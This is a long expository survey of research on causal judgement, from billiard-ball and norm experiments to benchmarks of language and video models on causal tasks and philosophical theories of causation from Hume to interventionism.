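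### Clips with up to twelve balls

It is easy to simulate what would have happened without one ball when only two or three are in play, but with a dozen, removing one could change every later collision. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026) made 20 clips with 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 balls. B went through the gate in every clip. Three groups of 50 people watched the clips. One group judged whether B would have gone through without A, another whether A influenced how B went through, and the third whether A caused B to go through.

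Across the clips, the third group's causal judgements correlated at 0.81 with the first group's whether-judgements and at 0.94 with the second group's how-judgements. Combining the two kinds of judgement hardly improved the fit. When the researchers fitted each person in the third group separately, how-causation alone best explained the judgements of 29 of the 50, whether-causation alone those of 12, and the combination those of 9.

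The whether-judgements also matched the simulation model less closely as the number of balls grew, while the how-judgements stayed close to it. In the most crowded clips, people gave nearly the same answers to both questions, although the right answers often differed. Lu and her co-authors suggest that people who can't simulate so many balls check whether a chain of contacts connects A to B, and use that to answer the whether-question as well. This would be a good shortcut in randomly generated clips, where the correlation between whether- and how-causation is about 0.7, but the researchers had deliberately chosen clips in which the two differed.

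Some of the mismatch may come from the model. It adds noise directly only to the first ball that A touches, whereas someone imagining 12 balls is presumably unsure about all of them. There were also only four clips for each number of balls. Even so, the results narrow what can be concluded from the 2021 experiments. People may judge causes by simulation when a scene is simple enough and by tracing contacts otherwise.

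### Image and video models

Researchers have given versions of these tasks to AI systems that take in pictures. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) turned one of Gerstenberg's billiard experiments into 18 still images showing two balls and their paths. The models rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that ball A went through the gate, and that it would have done so without the collision. Their answers were compared with those of small groups of people. This test is closer to the simulation experiments than to Michotte's, because the drawn paths already show the collision and the model only has to work out what would have happened without it.

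*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows Leslie and Keeble's idea of playing films backwards to test 13 video-generating systems on 1,232 real clips. These systems learn by removing noise from videos, and they usually make larger errors on videos that are improbable given their training. The researchers therefore counted how often each system made larger errors on the reversed clip than on the original. Several did so more than half the time, but people were considerably better at telling which way a clip was running.

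A system might detect that a video is running backwards without registering causes, so Xie and colleagues compared clips that showed a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer smashing a vase, with clips that did not, such as a car cruising along a road. Some of the systems that were best at detecting reversal, including Hunyuan-Video, did poorly on this comparison.

The resemblance to the infant study is loose. A launch played backwards is another ordinary launch with the objects' roles swapped, so infants who noticed the change could not have been reacting to something impossible. A vase reassembling itself is impossible, and a system could assign it a low probability because fragments never fly together in its training videos, whether or not it represents the hammer as the cause of the break.

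Gao, Wu and Chang tested language models that accept images on questions about photographs. Gao, Wu and Chang (2026), in *CCRV-Bench*, took 100 everyday scenes and asked 14 models to identify a causal relation, predict what would happen next, diagnose why an object was in its present state, and predict the effect of an intervention such as removing a support. They then asked each question again under four separate constraints. The model had to work with labels such as "Node_A" instead of the objects' names, give the coordinates of the relevant object, reject a false statement about the picture, or answer within a strict word limit. These were the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged over the four constraints:

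| Task | Plain question | Constrained question |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a causal relation | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Predict what happens next | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| Diagnose the cause of a state | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Predict the effect of an intervention | 94.2% | 76.6% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising causal relations than at using them to predict the effects of interventions. GPT-5.5's fall from 94.2% to 76.6% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Its four constrained scores are within six points of one another, and its intervention score fell furthest partly because it started highest.

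The type of constraint mattered much more. GPT-5.5 averaged 89.3% on plain questions, 65.7% under the word limit and 97.7% when it had to reject a false statement. Identifying the right objects, the mechanism and the conclusion were each worth a third of the marks, and an answer earned each third only if it had earned the ones before it. A model that left out the mechanism to save words therefore lost two thirds of the marks even if its conclusion was right. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on whether an answer was completely right in 77.5% of the cases they checked. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

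All these tests measure something different from Michotte's. His displays had no correct answer, and he studied how an observer's impression changed as he altered the timing by a few hundredths of a second. A photograph has no timing, and a question about what would happen if someone removed a shelf has a right answer that a model may know from text. To repeat Michotte's experiment with a model, researchers would have to show it clips that differed only in the delay or the gap, and check whether its descriptions changed at the same points as people's do. The model would also need enough frames. The delay that White's students noticed lasted two frames on a 60-frame-per-second display, so a system that samples a few frames per second would usually miss it.

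## Choosing which factor to call the cause

Removing a ball from a simulated collision tests whether the outcome would have happened without it. Courts apply the same but-for test to injuries. The test counts too many factors as causes in some cases and too few in others, though it seems a natural way to define a cause.

When a camper drops a lit match and a forest burns, both the match and the oxygen in the air were necessary for the fire. People say that the match caused the fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Psychologists call this causal selection, because people pick one of several necessary factors as "the cause".

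Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Suzy obviously broke the bottle. But if she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where two routes could each have produced the outcome but one stops the other from doing so. If the two stones had struck together, they would call it overdetermination.

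### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern deal with pre-emption by applying the but-for test with some facts held fixed. Roughly, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains, A caused B if A passes the but-for test given some suitable further condition. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, set out the definition in full. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

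- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, with those variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have removed the outcome.
- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

To apply this to the bottle, we need five variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each stone hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Billy's stone hits only if he throws and Suzy's stone hasn't already hit. Billy's stone didn't actually hit, so we may hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. Then neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's stone still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other facts we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause.

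It is strange to imagine that Billy throws on target and nothing stops his stone, yet it doesn't hit. This case is meant to isolate the route by which the bottle actually broke. When the stones strike together, the throws pass the test only as a pair, so the definition makes each throw part of the cause.

The result depends on which variables we include. A graph with only the two throws and the shattering would not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which builds on Halpern's definition, also describes a later, rival definition by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

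Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts the oxygen as a cause, because the oxygen passes the simple but-for test. More generally, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) points out that two situations can have causal models of exactly the same form even though people judge their causes differently.

### The professor and the pens

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published an experiment that shows what else affects which factor people call the cause. In its story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

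The problem would not have arisen if either the professor or the assistant had left the pens alone, yet people tend to say that the professor caused it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) reports a repetition of Knobe and Fraser's experiment, with average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The difference was smaller than in the original, but still statistically significant.

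Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, distinguish two kinds of norm that could affect which factor people call the cause. Statistical norms concern what usually happens, such as cloudy winters in Oregon, and prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen, such as professors buying their own pens. Oxygen seems to be in the background because it is statistically normal. If people kept striking matches in a place that hardly ever had oxygen, and a fire started on the one day it did, the oxygen would look much more like the cause.

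The professor breaks a prescriptive norm but not a statistical one, since professors typically take pens. When Phillips and others changed the story so that professors were allowed to take them, people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Roxborough and Cumby made the two kinds of norm conflict, telling people that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors weren't allowed to but always did. People still tended to pick the professor. In a study of stories about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views reached opposing judgements about what caused the outcome.

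How people judge one factor also depends on how normal the others are. In one story, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice is high enough, and both happen. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed a total above 11 than when he needed a total above 2, although the coin was the same in both versions.

### When either factor is enough

In all these stories, the outcome needs both factors. Icard and colleagues also tested cases where either factor is enough. In one story, Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. The detector needs two people in some versions and only one in others. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off.

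Across four such stories about prescriptive norms, and four more about statistical norms, the mean ratings were:

| | Factor is normal | Factor is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive norm, outcome needs both | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Prescriptive norm, either is enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical norm, outcome needs both | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical norm, either is enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

People judged a factor that broke a norm to be more of a cause when the outcome needed both factors, and less of one when either factor was enough. The first effect was well known, but the second was new. These results exclude participants who failed comprehension questions about the story, leaving 426 of 480 for prescriptive norms and 370 of 480 for statistical norms.

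### Two models of the pattern

Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a model in which people judge causes by imagining alternatives. In the model, to judge whether factor C caused an outcome when another factor, A, was also present, people imagine the situation many times, and they imagine C happening more often the more normal it is. When they imagine C absent, they keep A in place and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether C was necessary. When they imagine C present, they let A vary and check whether the outcome still occurs, which tests whether C is reliably sufficient. C's score is the proportion of checks it passes.

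When the outcome needs both factors, it always disappears without C, and with C it occurs only as often as A does. So the score is:

score = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

When either factor is enough to produce the outcome, A would produce it without C. C therefore fails every test of necessity but passes every test of sufficiency, so its score is P(C).

Suppose one factor has probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. If the outcome needs both, the rare factor scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the common one scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either is enough, the rare factor scores 0.1 and the common one 0.9.

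The formula also fits the story about the dice. A total above 2 has probability 35/36 and a total above 11 has probability 1/36, so the coin scores about 0.99 in the easy version and 0.51 in the hard one.

Icard and colleagues interpret P(C) as how readily people imagine C, and assume that people more readily imagine both what usually happens and what ought to happen. For prescriptive norms, P(C) can't be a frequency, because the professors in the story take pens all the time. The model has no method for assigning a number to a broken rule, so for moral cases it predicts only which ratings should be higher.

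Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed a simpler idea, that people call a factor the cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the situations they imagine. In 1,000 imagined situations, the rare factor might be present in 100 and the common one in 900, with both present in 90. If the outcome occurs whenever both factors are present and never otherwise, it occurs in 90 of the 100 situations with the rare factor and 90 of the 900 with the common one. The contingency (ΔP) is therefore 0.9 for the rare factor and 0.1 for the common one. Correcting for how much each variable varies gives correlations of 0.94 and 0.10. If either factor is enough to produce the outcome, the two correlations swap.

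The two models differ mainly in cases where either factor alone is enough. In Icard's formula, C's score doesn't depend on the other factor's probability. In Quillien's, C scores higher when the other factor is rare, and zero when the other factor is certain, because C then never changes the outcome. To compare the models, Quillien used data that Morris and others had collected about a casino game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. The researchers varied the proportion of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100%, and people rated how much his first draw caused him to win.

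When Joe needed both draws to win, the best version of Quillien's model had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, higher than any other model. When either draw was enough, Quillien's and Icard's models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.64. People rated the first draw higher when the second was less likely to win, as Quillien's model predicts, but the effect was weak and came mostly from cases where the second draw was certain to win.

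Quillien acknowledges that his model gives the wrong answer about the bottle. It assigns some causal strength to Billy's throw because, in many imagined situations, Billy's stone would have made the difference. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the right answer about the bottle but, unlike Quillien's model, gives no basis for choosing between the match and the oxygen.

### Why norms affect the choice

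One explanation is that norms change which alternatives come to mind. *Graded Causation and Defaults*, by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, adds this idea to Halpern and Pearl's definition by ranking causes by how normal the imagined alternative is. A world where the professor leaves the pens alone and the assistant takes one is more normal than the reverse, so the professor is the better cause. There is some direct evidence for this explanation. When asked how a story might have gone differently, people tend to mention alternatives that are common or morally good, and they rate such alternatives as more relevant. The explanation would also account for why prescriptive and statistical norms have similar effects. But Icard and colleagues point out that their experiments did not test whether people sample alternatives in this way.

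A rival explanation is that people hear "cause" as something close to "blame". "The professor caused the problem" sounds like an accusation. *Following the FAD* takes a view of this kind. It describes experiments in which ordinary people's judgements about variations of a simple scenario did not match Halpern and Pearl's definition or two theories that add normality to it. It then brings the two normality theories into line with the results by treating causal statements as assigning responsibility. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado point to another factor that experimenters often neglect, what the people in a story know. This could affect blame, since we blame people less for what they could not foresee.

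The reversal is the best evidence against the blame explanation. If blame raised the ratings of wrongdoers, Billy should have seemed more of a cause whenever he broke the rule, but he seemed less of one when either person's action was enough. Blame also can't explain the results with dice. Still, it may play some part. Wrongdoing raised ratings less in one of Icard's stories, where it had a good result. When the outcome needed both factors, breaking a prescriptive norm raised ratings by 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 for a statistical norm. Blame could explain this difference, but the stories were different and the prescriptive violations may just have been more striking.

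A third possibility is that people select causes to point out useful places to intervene. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who chooses which cause to mention to a listener who will use the information to manipulate the outcome. The best choice is the rarer factor when the outcome requires both factors, and the more common one when either is enough.

The figures used above show why. If the outcome needs both factors, it occurs 9% of the time. Ensuring that the rare factor is present raises this to 90%, while ensuring that the common one is present raises it only to 10%. If either factor is enough, the outcome occurs 91% of the time. Removing the common factor cuts this to 10%, while removing the rare one cuts it only to 90%.

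This reasoning works less well when the aim is to prevent an outcome that needs both factors, because removing either one would always prevent it. The receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left one behind. Perhaps the professor is the better target because the assistants are entitled to the pens, but then the norm matters because it affects what is fair to ask of people, not because it makes one intervention more effective.

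People could reach a causal judgement by considering alternatives, and the judgement could be useful because it guides intervention, so the two ideas are compatible. Quillien's model fits both, because a factor that correlates with the outcome across many imagined situations is usually a good one to change.

The choice of verb also affects how we should interpret these experiments. Many people who deny that oxygen caused the fire would accept that it enabled the fire. If a questionnaire offers only "caused", people may give a factor a low rating because another verb fits better, even if they think it played a causal role. Some verbs also imply more blame than others, and the motion-detector story avoids some of this difficulty by asking about a neutral event instead of a "problem". Gerstenberg and his co-authors discuss how their simulation model could represent the meanings of different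 causal verbs by combining the distinct ways a ball can affect the outcome. "Cause" and "enable" would then describe different causal facts, whereas in the pen story the two people's acts have the same causal role and only the norms differ.

### Language models on stories

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgement and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether Billy caused a merry-go-round horse to break. They counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes. This gave 48 stories with the answer "yes", 50 with "no" and 46 ambiguous ones.

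GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43% of the stories, while always answering "no" would have scored 35%. The older models also weighed norms differently from people. An abnormal event made people about 25 percentage points more likely to say yes. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was even more sensitive to abnormality, while some smaller models were not sensitive to it. People gave more weight to broken rules than to unusual events, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite. A related model could identify which factors a causal story contained with about 86% accuracy, so the difficulty was not just in reading the stories.

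Zhang and colleagues built the theory into a method called HCR-Reasoner (originally AC-Reason). A language model lists the events in a story and labels each one, for example as necessary, sufficient, intended or in breach of a norm. A fixed procedure then turns the labels into a yes or no answer. They tested the method on 187 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. About three quarters of the questions were about causes and the rest were about intentions. The method raised GPT-4's score from 66.8% to 75.5%. Individual people averaged 69.6%.

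The human figure is low because the correct answer was whatever the majority said. On a story that divides people 51 to 49, nearly half of them count as wrong. A system that scores above 69.6% therefore predicts the majority's answer better than a typical person does, but this doesn't mean it reasons better about causes.

Zhang and colleagues also built a larger set of 1,093 questions, on which their method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.8% to 71.8%. Models that reason at length gained more, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 57.1% to 69.7%. But the test probably favours the method, because GPT-4o wrote 930 of the questions by rewriting existing stories and keeping their answers, and Zhang and colleagues used their own procedure to check that the labels led to those answers. The procedure also seems to conflict with the evidence on norms. When either of two simultaneous events would have been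 enough, it selects the one with more responsibility, based on broken norms and intentions. That would presumably make Billy more of a cause because he broke the rule, whereas people rated him as less of one.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a harder version of the task and reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the causal judgement questions correctly. The model often reasoned correctly about what would have happened otherwise, then concluded that someone was a cause when people thought she wasn't. A reasoner who applied the but-for test consistently would give the same answers, which are scored as wrong.

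These models all date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a test of norm effects in the strongest models of 2026. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses the BIG-Bench Hard stories, but its prompt states that ordinary people call a factor the cause when it is abnormal, prohibited or a deliberate choice that stands out. A model can follow this prompt without having the tendency itself. The prompt also omits that the effect reverses when either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome.

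### Language models on neuron diagrams

Philosophers often study pre-emption with neuron diagrams, which David Lewis made popular. Circles stand for neurons that fire or stay silent, and lines between them show which neurons stimulate or block others. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned 25 of these diagrams into text. In the simplest, C makes D happen and D makes E happen. A would make B happen, and B would also make E happen, but C prevents B. The task is to work out whether E occurs and what causes it, given that A and C both occur. The correct answer is that E occurs and is caused by C and D, while A is only a backup, like Billy's throw.

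| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The older GPT-3.5 had found the right causes in only one diagram. GPT-4's results are not directly comparable with the other three in the table, because Vervoort and Nikolaev later asked for short answers that named only the earliest causes. That change may partly explain why o3-mini did so badly. All the models had more trouble with complicated diagrams.

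Since the letters have no everyday meaning, norms play no part in this test. But it still relies on human intuition, because the correct answers are those that experts find intuitive or, for diagrams the literature doesn't discuss, those that Vervoort and Nikolaev found intuitive. They then devised a definition of cause to fit all 25. Under this definition, as under Halpern and Pearl's, the backup route stays blocked when we work out what would have happened without the cause.

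Some of these intuitions are controversial. In one diagram, C sets off a threat to E and also something that stops the threat. Each step from C to E looks causal, but experts mostly deny that C caused E. Likewise, a falling rock may make a hiker duck, and ducking may save her life, but it would be odd to say the rock caused her to survive. GPT-4 made a more basic error on the diagram, concluding that E did not happen.

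### Should a model agree with people?

Agreement with human causal judgements is a reasonable standard when a model has to interpret what someone means. A person who asks what caused a forest fire wants to hear about the match, not the oxygen. If someone says "the professor caused the problem", the model's interpretation should include that the speaker probably thinks the professor broke a rule.

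Matching people's causal judgements is a worse standard for other purposes, such as accident investigation. An investigator needs to know about the normal conditions as well as the abnormal event, because the cheapest way to prevent the next accident may be to change a condition that everyone takes for granted. A model that named only the person who broke a rule would be a poor assistant to the investigator, even if it accurately predicted what most people would call the cause.

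People also disagree with one another. Almost a third of the stories in *MoCa* were ambiguous, and judgements about the abortion and euthanasia stories depended on people's moral views, so a model that agreed with one group would disagree with the other. Nie and colleagues reported "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that a higher score is always better.

Training can also give models human biases that their developers may not want. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studied a similar effect in judgements about intention, where people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad. The models it tested showed little of this bias before developers trained them to follow instructions and more afterwards.

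Some questions about these stories have answers that don't depend on anyone's sense of what is normal. The rules of a neuron diagram determine whether E fires, and the rules of the motion detector determine whether it would have gone off without Billy. GPT-4's answer that E did not occur was therefore wrong. Its answers about who or what deserves to be called the cause are harder to grade, and a single score for agreement with people mixes the two kinds of error.

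## Philosophical accounts of what causation is

Philosophers have also asked what all causes have in common, including those people don't mention. In this broad sense, the match and the oxygen both help to cause the fire. Two cases are useful for comparing the answers. In the first, falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and the storm that follows. In the second, a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies.

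### Hume on necessary connection

Hume believed that all our ideas come from experience. We can imagine a golden mountain without having seen one by combining the ideas of gold and of a mountain, which we got from things we have seen. Hume therefore asked which experience gives us the idea of a cause.

When a billiard ball strikes another, we see it arrive and the other ball move off, but we don't see anything that forces the other ball to move. We can't discover such a thing by reasoning either, because we can imagine the struck ball staying where it is without contradicting ourselves. Watching more collisions reveals nothing new in the balls, but after enough of them we come to expect the struck ball to move. Hume concluded that our idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect comes from this feeling of expectation.

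He gave two definitions in *A Treatise of Human Nature*:

- A cause is an object that comes before another and touches it, where all objects like the one stand in the same relation to objects like the other.
- A cause is an object that comes before another and touches it, and is so united with it that thinking of one leads the mind to think of the other, and perceiving one gives the mind a livelier idea of the other.

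As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains, Hume's two definitions of cause can conflict. Two kinds of event might always occur together without anyone noticing, and someone might come to expect one kind of event to follow another even though they don't always occur together. Some scholars think Hume was describing what happens in the world and then what happens in the observer's mind, in which case the definitions need not match.

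Scholars also disagree about whether Hume thought causation in the world was anything more than constant succession. On one reading, he thought it was not. On another, he was a sceptic who thought that we can't justify any causal claim that goes beyond what we have observed. On a third, he was a realist about hidden powers. Galen Strawson, who defends the third reading, distinguishes causation as it is in objects from what we know of it, and argues that Hume's definitions cover only the latter.

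The realist reading has some support in the texts. Hume complained that his definitions relied on something "extraneous and foreign" to the cause, which would be odd if he thought they were complete. He also wrote that we are ignorant of the "powers and forces" on which the course of nature depends. But if all ideas come from experience and we never experience a power, it is unclear what he could have meant by saying that powers exist. Realists reply that we can suppose something exists without having a clear idea of it. Even so, Hume's arguments seem to support at most the view that we can't tell whether hidden powers exist.

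### Regularities and laws

Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, turns Hume's criteria into an account of causation itself. On this account, an event c causes an event e if and only if c is next to e in space and time, e comes after c, and events like e regularly follow events like c. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that this would make day the cause of night and night the cause of day.

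Later versions use laws of nature. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) sets out a typical one before rejecting it. On this version, c is a cause of e if c belongs to a set of actual conditions, none of them superfluous, that together guarantee e given the laws. This works well for the forest fire. A lit match doesn't guarantee a fire by itself, but the match, the oxygen and the dry wood together do. They wouldn't if any of them were missing, so each is a cause.

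The barometer is a much harder case for this account. Suppose the barometer is working, so its reading drops only when the pressure does, and the air is so moist that any fall in pressure will bring a storm. Given the laws and these circumstances, the drop in the reading guarantees a storm, and the other conditions alone don't. The account therefore wrongly counts the drop in the reading as a cause of the storm. Requiring causes to come before their effects doesn't help, because the reading drops before the storm arrives.

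The best reply is to compare cases in which the pressure is the same. In the earlier figures, storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days whatever the barometer reads, so the reading doesn't change the chance of a storm once we know the pressure. On this probabilistic version of the account, a cause must make its effect more likely even when other relevant factors stay the same.

The difficulty is saying which factors are relevant without mentioning causes. Kistler describes a study of thyroid disease in which smokers were more likely than non-smokers to survive for twenty years. When the researchers compared people of similar ages, smokers did worse in six of the seven age groups, and there was hardly any difference in the other. The researchers were right to hold age fixed because it was a confounder, but holding fixed the state of people's lungs would have been a mistake, since smoking does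 some of its harm through the lungs. We therefore need to know some causes to find others, which philosophers summarise as "no causes in, no causes out".

Holding the common cause fixed might not always be enough either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines a chemical reaction that yields a certain substance 80% of the time, and yields a by-product exactly when it yields the substance. Even if we know the reaction took place, we can infer from the by-product that the substance is there too, yet neither causes the other. An unobserved intermediate step might explain the link, but there need not be one.

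The regularity account explains the gardener case better, if an absence can be one of the conditions. The dry soil, the lack of rain and the fact that nobody watered the plant together guarantee its death. But we have to give up Hume's requirement that causes touch their effects, because a failure to water a plant has no obvious location. The account also doesn't distinguish the gardener's failure from that of everyone else who didn't water the plant.

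### What would have happened otherwise

In another book, Hume added that where there is a cause, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He presented this as a restatement of his regularity definition, but Lewis pointed out that it is a different idea and built his own account on it. On Lewis's account, if c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c. c is a cause of e if and only if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e.

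Lewis determines what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If the reading had not dropped, there would have been no storm" is true if some world with neither the drop nor the storm is closer to ours than any world with the storm but without the drop.

In one possible world where the barometer reading doesn't drop, the pressure never fell, so there was no storm. In another, the pressure fell but the barometer stuck. Lewis argues that the second world is closer to ours, because it matches ours exactly until just before the reading would have dropped, and then needs only a small violation of our laws. The storm still comes in that world, so it doesn't depend on the reading.

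Chains of dependence deal with some cases of pre-emption. Suppose Suzy wants to break a neighbour's window, but stays at home because Billy has decided to do it. If Billy hadn't decided to, Suzy would have broken the window, so the breakage doesn't depend on his decision. But once his stone is in the air, Suzy is at home and can't throw one in its place. The breakage depends on the stone's flight, and the flight depends on the decision, so the decision is a cause.

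Chains of dependence don't help when Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's stone is just behind hers, so there is no stage at which the shattering depends on her stone. Lewis therefore replaced dependence with influence in *Causation as Influence* (2004, first published in 2000). Roughly, c influences e if a substantial range of small changes to c would have changed whether, when or how e occurred. One event causes another if a chain of influence connects them.

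If Suzy had thrown a heavier stone, or thrown slightly later, the bottle would have shattered a little differently. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. His stone exerts a tiny gravitational pull on hers, but Lewis thinks we can ignore such effects. The new account also handles a case in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

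The verdict on the bottle depends on how large the changes are allowed to be, since Billy's stone would have arrived first if he had thrown it early enough. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, raises a different objection, using a type of example associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which somebody stands ready to step in but never has to. For the bottle, we could imagine a bystander who would make it shatter at exactly the same moment and in the same way, however Suzy threw. He does nothing, because she throws just as he wants. Her throw breaks the bottle, but changing it would not have changed the shattering.

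A defender of influence could divide the stone's flight into smaller steps, but the bystander could be watching those too. Lewis can't rely on the fact that nobody could really be so quick or precise, because he wanted his account to cover any causation we can imagine, including magic spells.

On Lewis's account, the gardener's failure to water the plant is a cause of its death, since the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. Baltimore (2011) points out that Lewis counted absences as causes and effects but denied that they are events. One end of the causal relation is therefore missing, a problem Lewis said everyone faces. The plant would also have lived if the President had watered it, so by the same reasoning the President's omission is a cause too. Lewis could accept this for the broad sense of "cause" and reply that which causes we bother to mention is a separate question.

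### What an intervention would change

In James Woodward's 2003 version of interventionism, X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Like Lewis, Woodward asks what would have happened otherwise, but he answers this using the conditions on an intervention instead of the closeness of possible worlds.

Interventionism gives clear answers in both test cases. Pinning the barometer's needle doesn't affect the storm, so the reading is not a cause of it. Watering the plant would have saved it, so the failure to water it is a cause of its death.

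The account is especially good at explaining causes that work in opposite directions. Switching on a computer starts calculations that warm it and a fan that cools it. If the two influences cancel exactly, its temperature stays the same, so switching it on is not a total cause of its temperature. But if we kept the fan off, switching the computer on would make it hotter. Woodward therefore also defines a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause of Y if a path of direct causes leads from X to Y, and an intervention on X would change Y while we hold every variable off that path fixed at some value. Someone who says that switching on the computer heats it and someone who denies it may both be right, because the first may mean that it is a contributing cause and the second that it is not a total cause.

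The hardest cases for interventionism are causes on which no intervention seems possible. A natural event can meet the conditions on an intervention, so volcanoes are not a problem even though people can't set them off. But anything that moved the moon would probably affect the tides in other ways, for instance through its own gravity. A state of the whole universe is harder still, because nothing outside the universe could change it.

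One reply is that an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be enough that we can describe it coherently and that a well-supported theory lets us work out what would follow. For example, we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would be like if the moon were further away. This reply seems right, but the answer then depends mostly on the theory of gravity. The idea of an intervention helps us choose which calculation to do, but it doesn't explain what makes the answer true.

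### Is interventionism circular?

A more basic objection is that interventionism explains causation in terms of causation. To intervene on X is to cause it to change, and the other conditions on an intervention also refer to causes. Only someone who already understood what a cause is could understand these conditions.

Woodward accepts that his account doesn't reduce causal facts to non-causal ones, but denies that this makes it viciously circular. To find out whether moving the needle affects storms, we need to know that a hand moves the needle and that the hand doesn't affect storms in some other way, but not whether the needle affects storms. The account therefore explains one causal relation by means of others. If this were impossible, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about causes from experiments.

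The interventionist account isn't trivial, because it conflicts with others. If gravity had turned out to act across empty space with nothing passing between the bodies, interventionists would still call it a cause, but people who think a cause must be physically connected to its effect would not.

This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what causal claims commit us to, or how to test them, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what causation ultimately consists in. We can explain the needle's lack of influence by what the hand does, and what the hand does by a further intervention, but we never reach a fact that isn't causal. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* contrasts accounts of this kind, including Cartwright's and Woodward's, with Lewis's attempt to explain causation in more fundamental terms.

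Woodward's *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) presents interventionism as a contribution to methodology, not as a theory of the metaphysics of causation. If we accept this, the circularity objection doesn't apply, but interventionism also no longer competes with Lewis's account or the regularity account, because it answers a different question.

### Physical processes

Other philosophers distinguish causes by their physical connection to their effects. When a rotating lamp sweeps a spot of light along a wall, the spot looks like a moving object, but its position at one moment doesn't cause its position at the next. If the wall is far enough away, the spot can travel faster than light.

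Wesley Salmon's test for a causal process was whether it can carry a mark. If a spot of light is moving along a wall and someone puts a red filter next to the wall at one point, the spot turns red there but doesn't stay red as it moves on. But a scratched ball keeps its scratch as it rolls. However, some shadows also pass this test. When a passenger holds a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow gains the flag's shadow and carries it along the wall.

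Salmon and Phil Dowe later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, whose total stays the same when things interact. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe claims that a set of causal processes and interactions, understood in terms of these quantities, must link a cause to its effect. A moving ball is a causal process because it has momentum, and a collision between two balls is a causal interaction because they exchange momentum.

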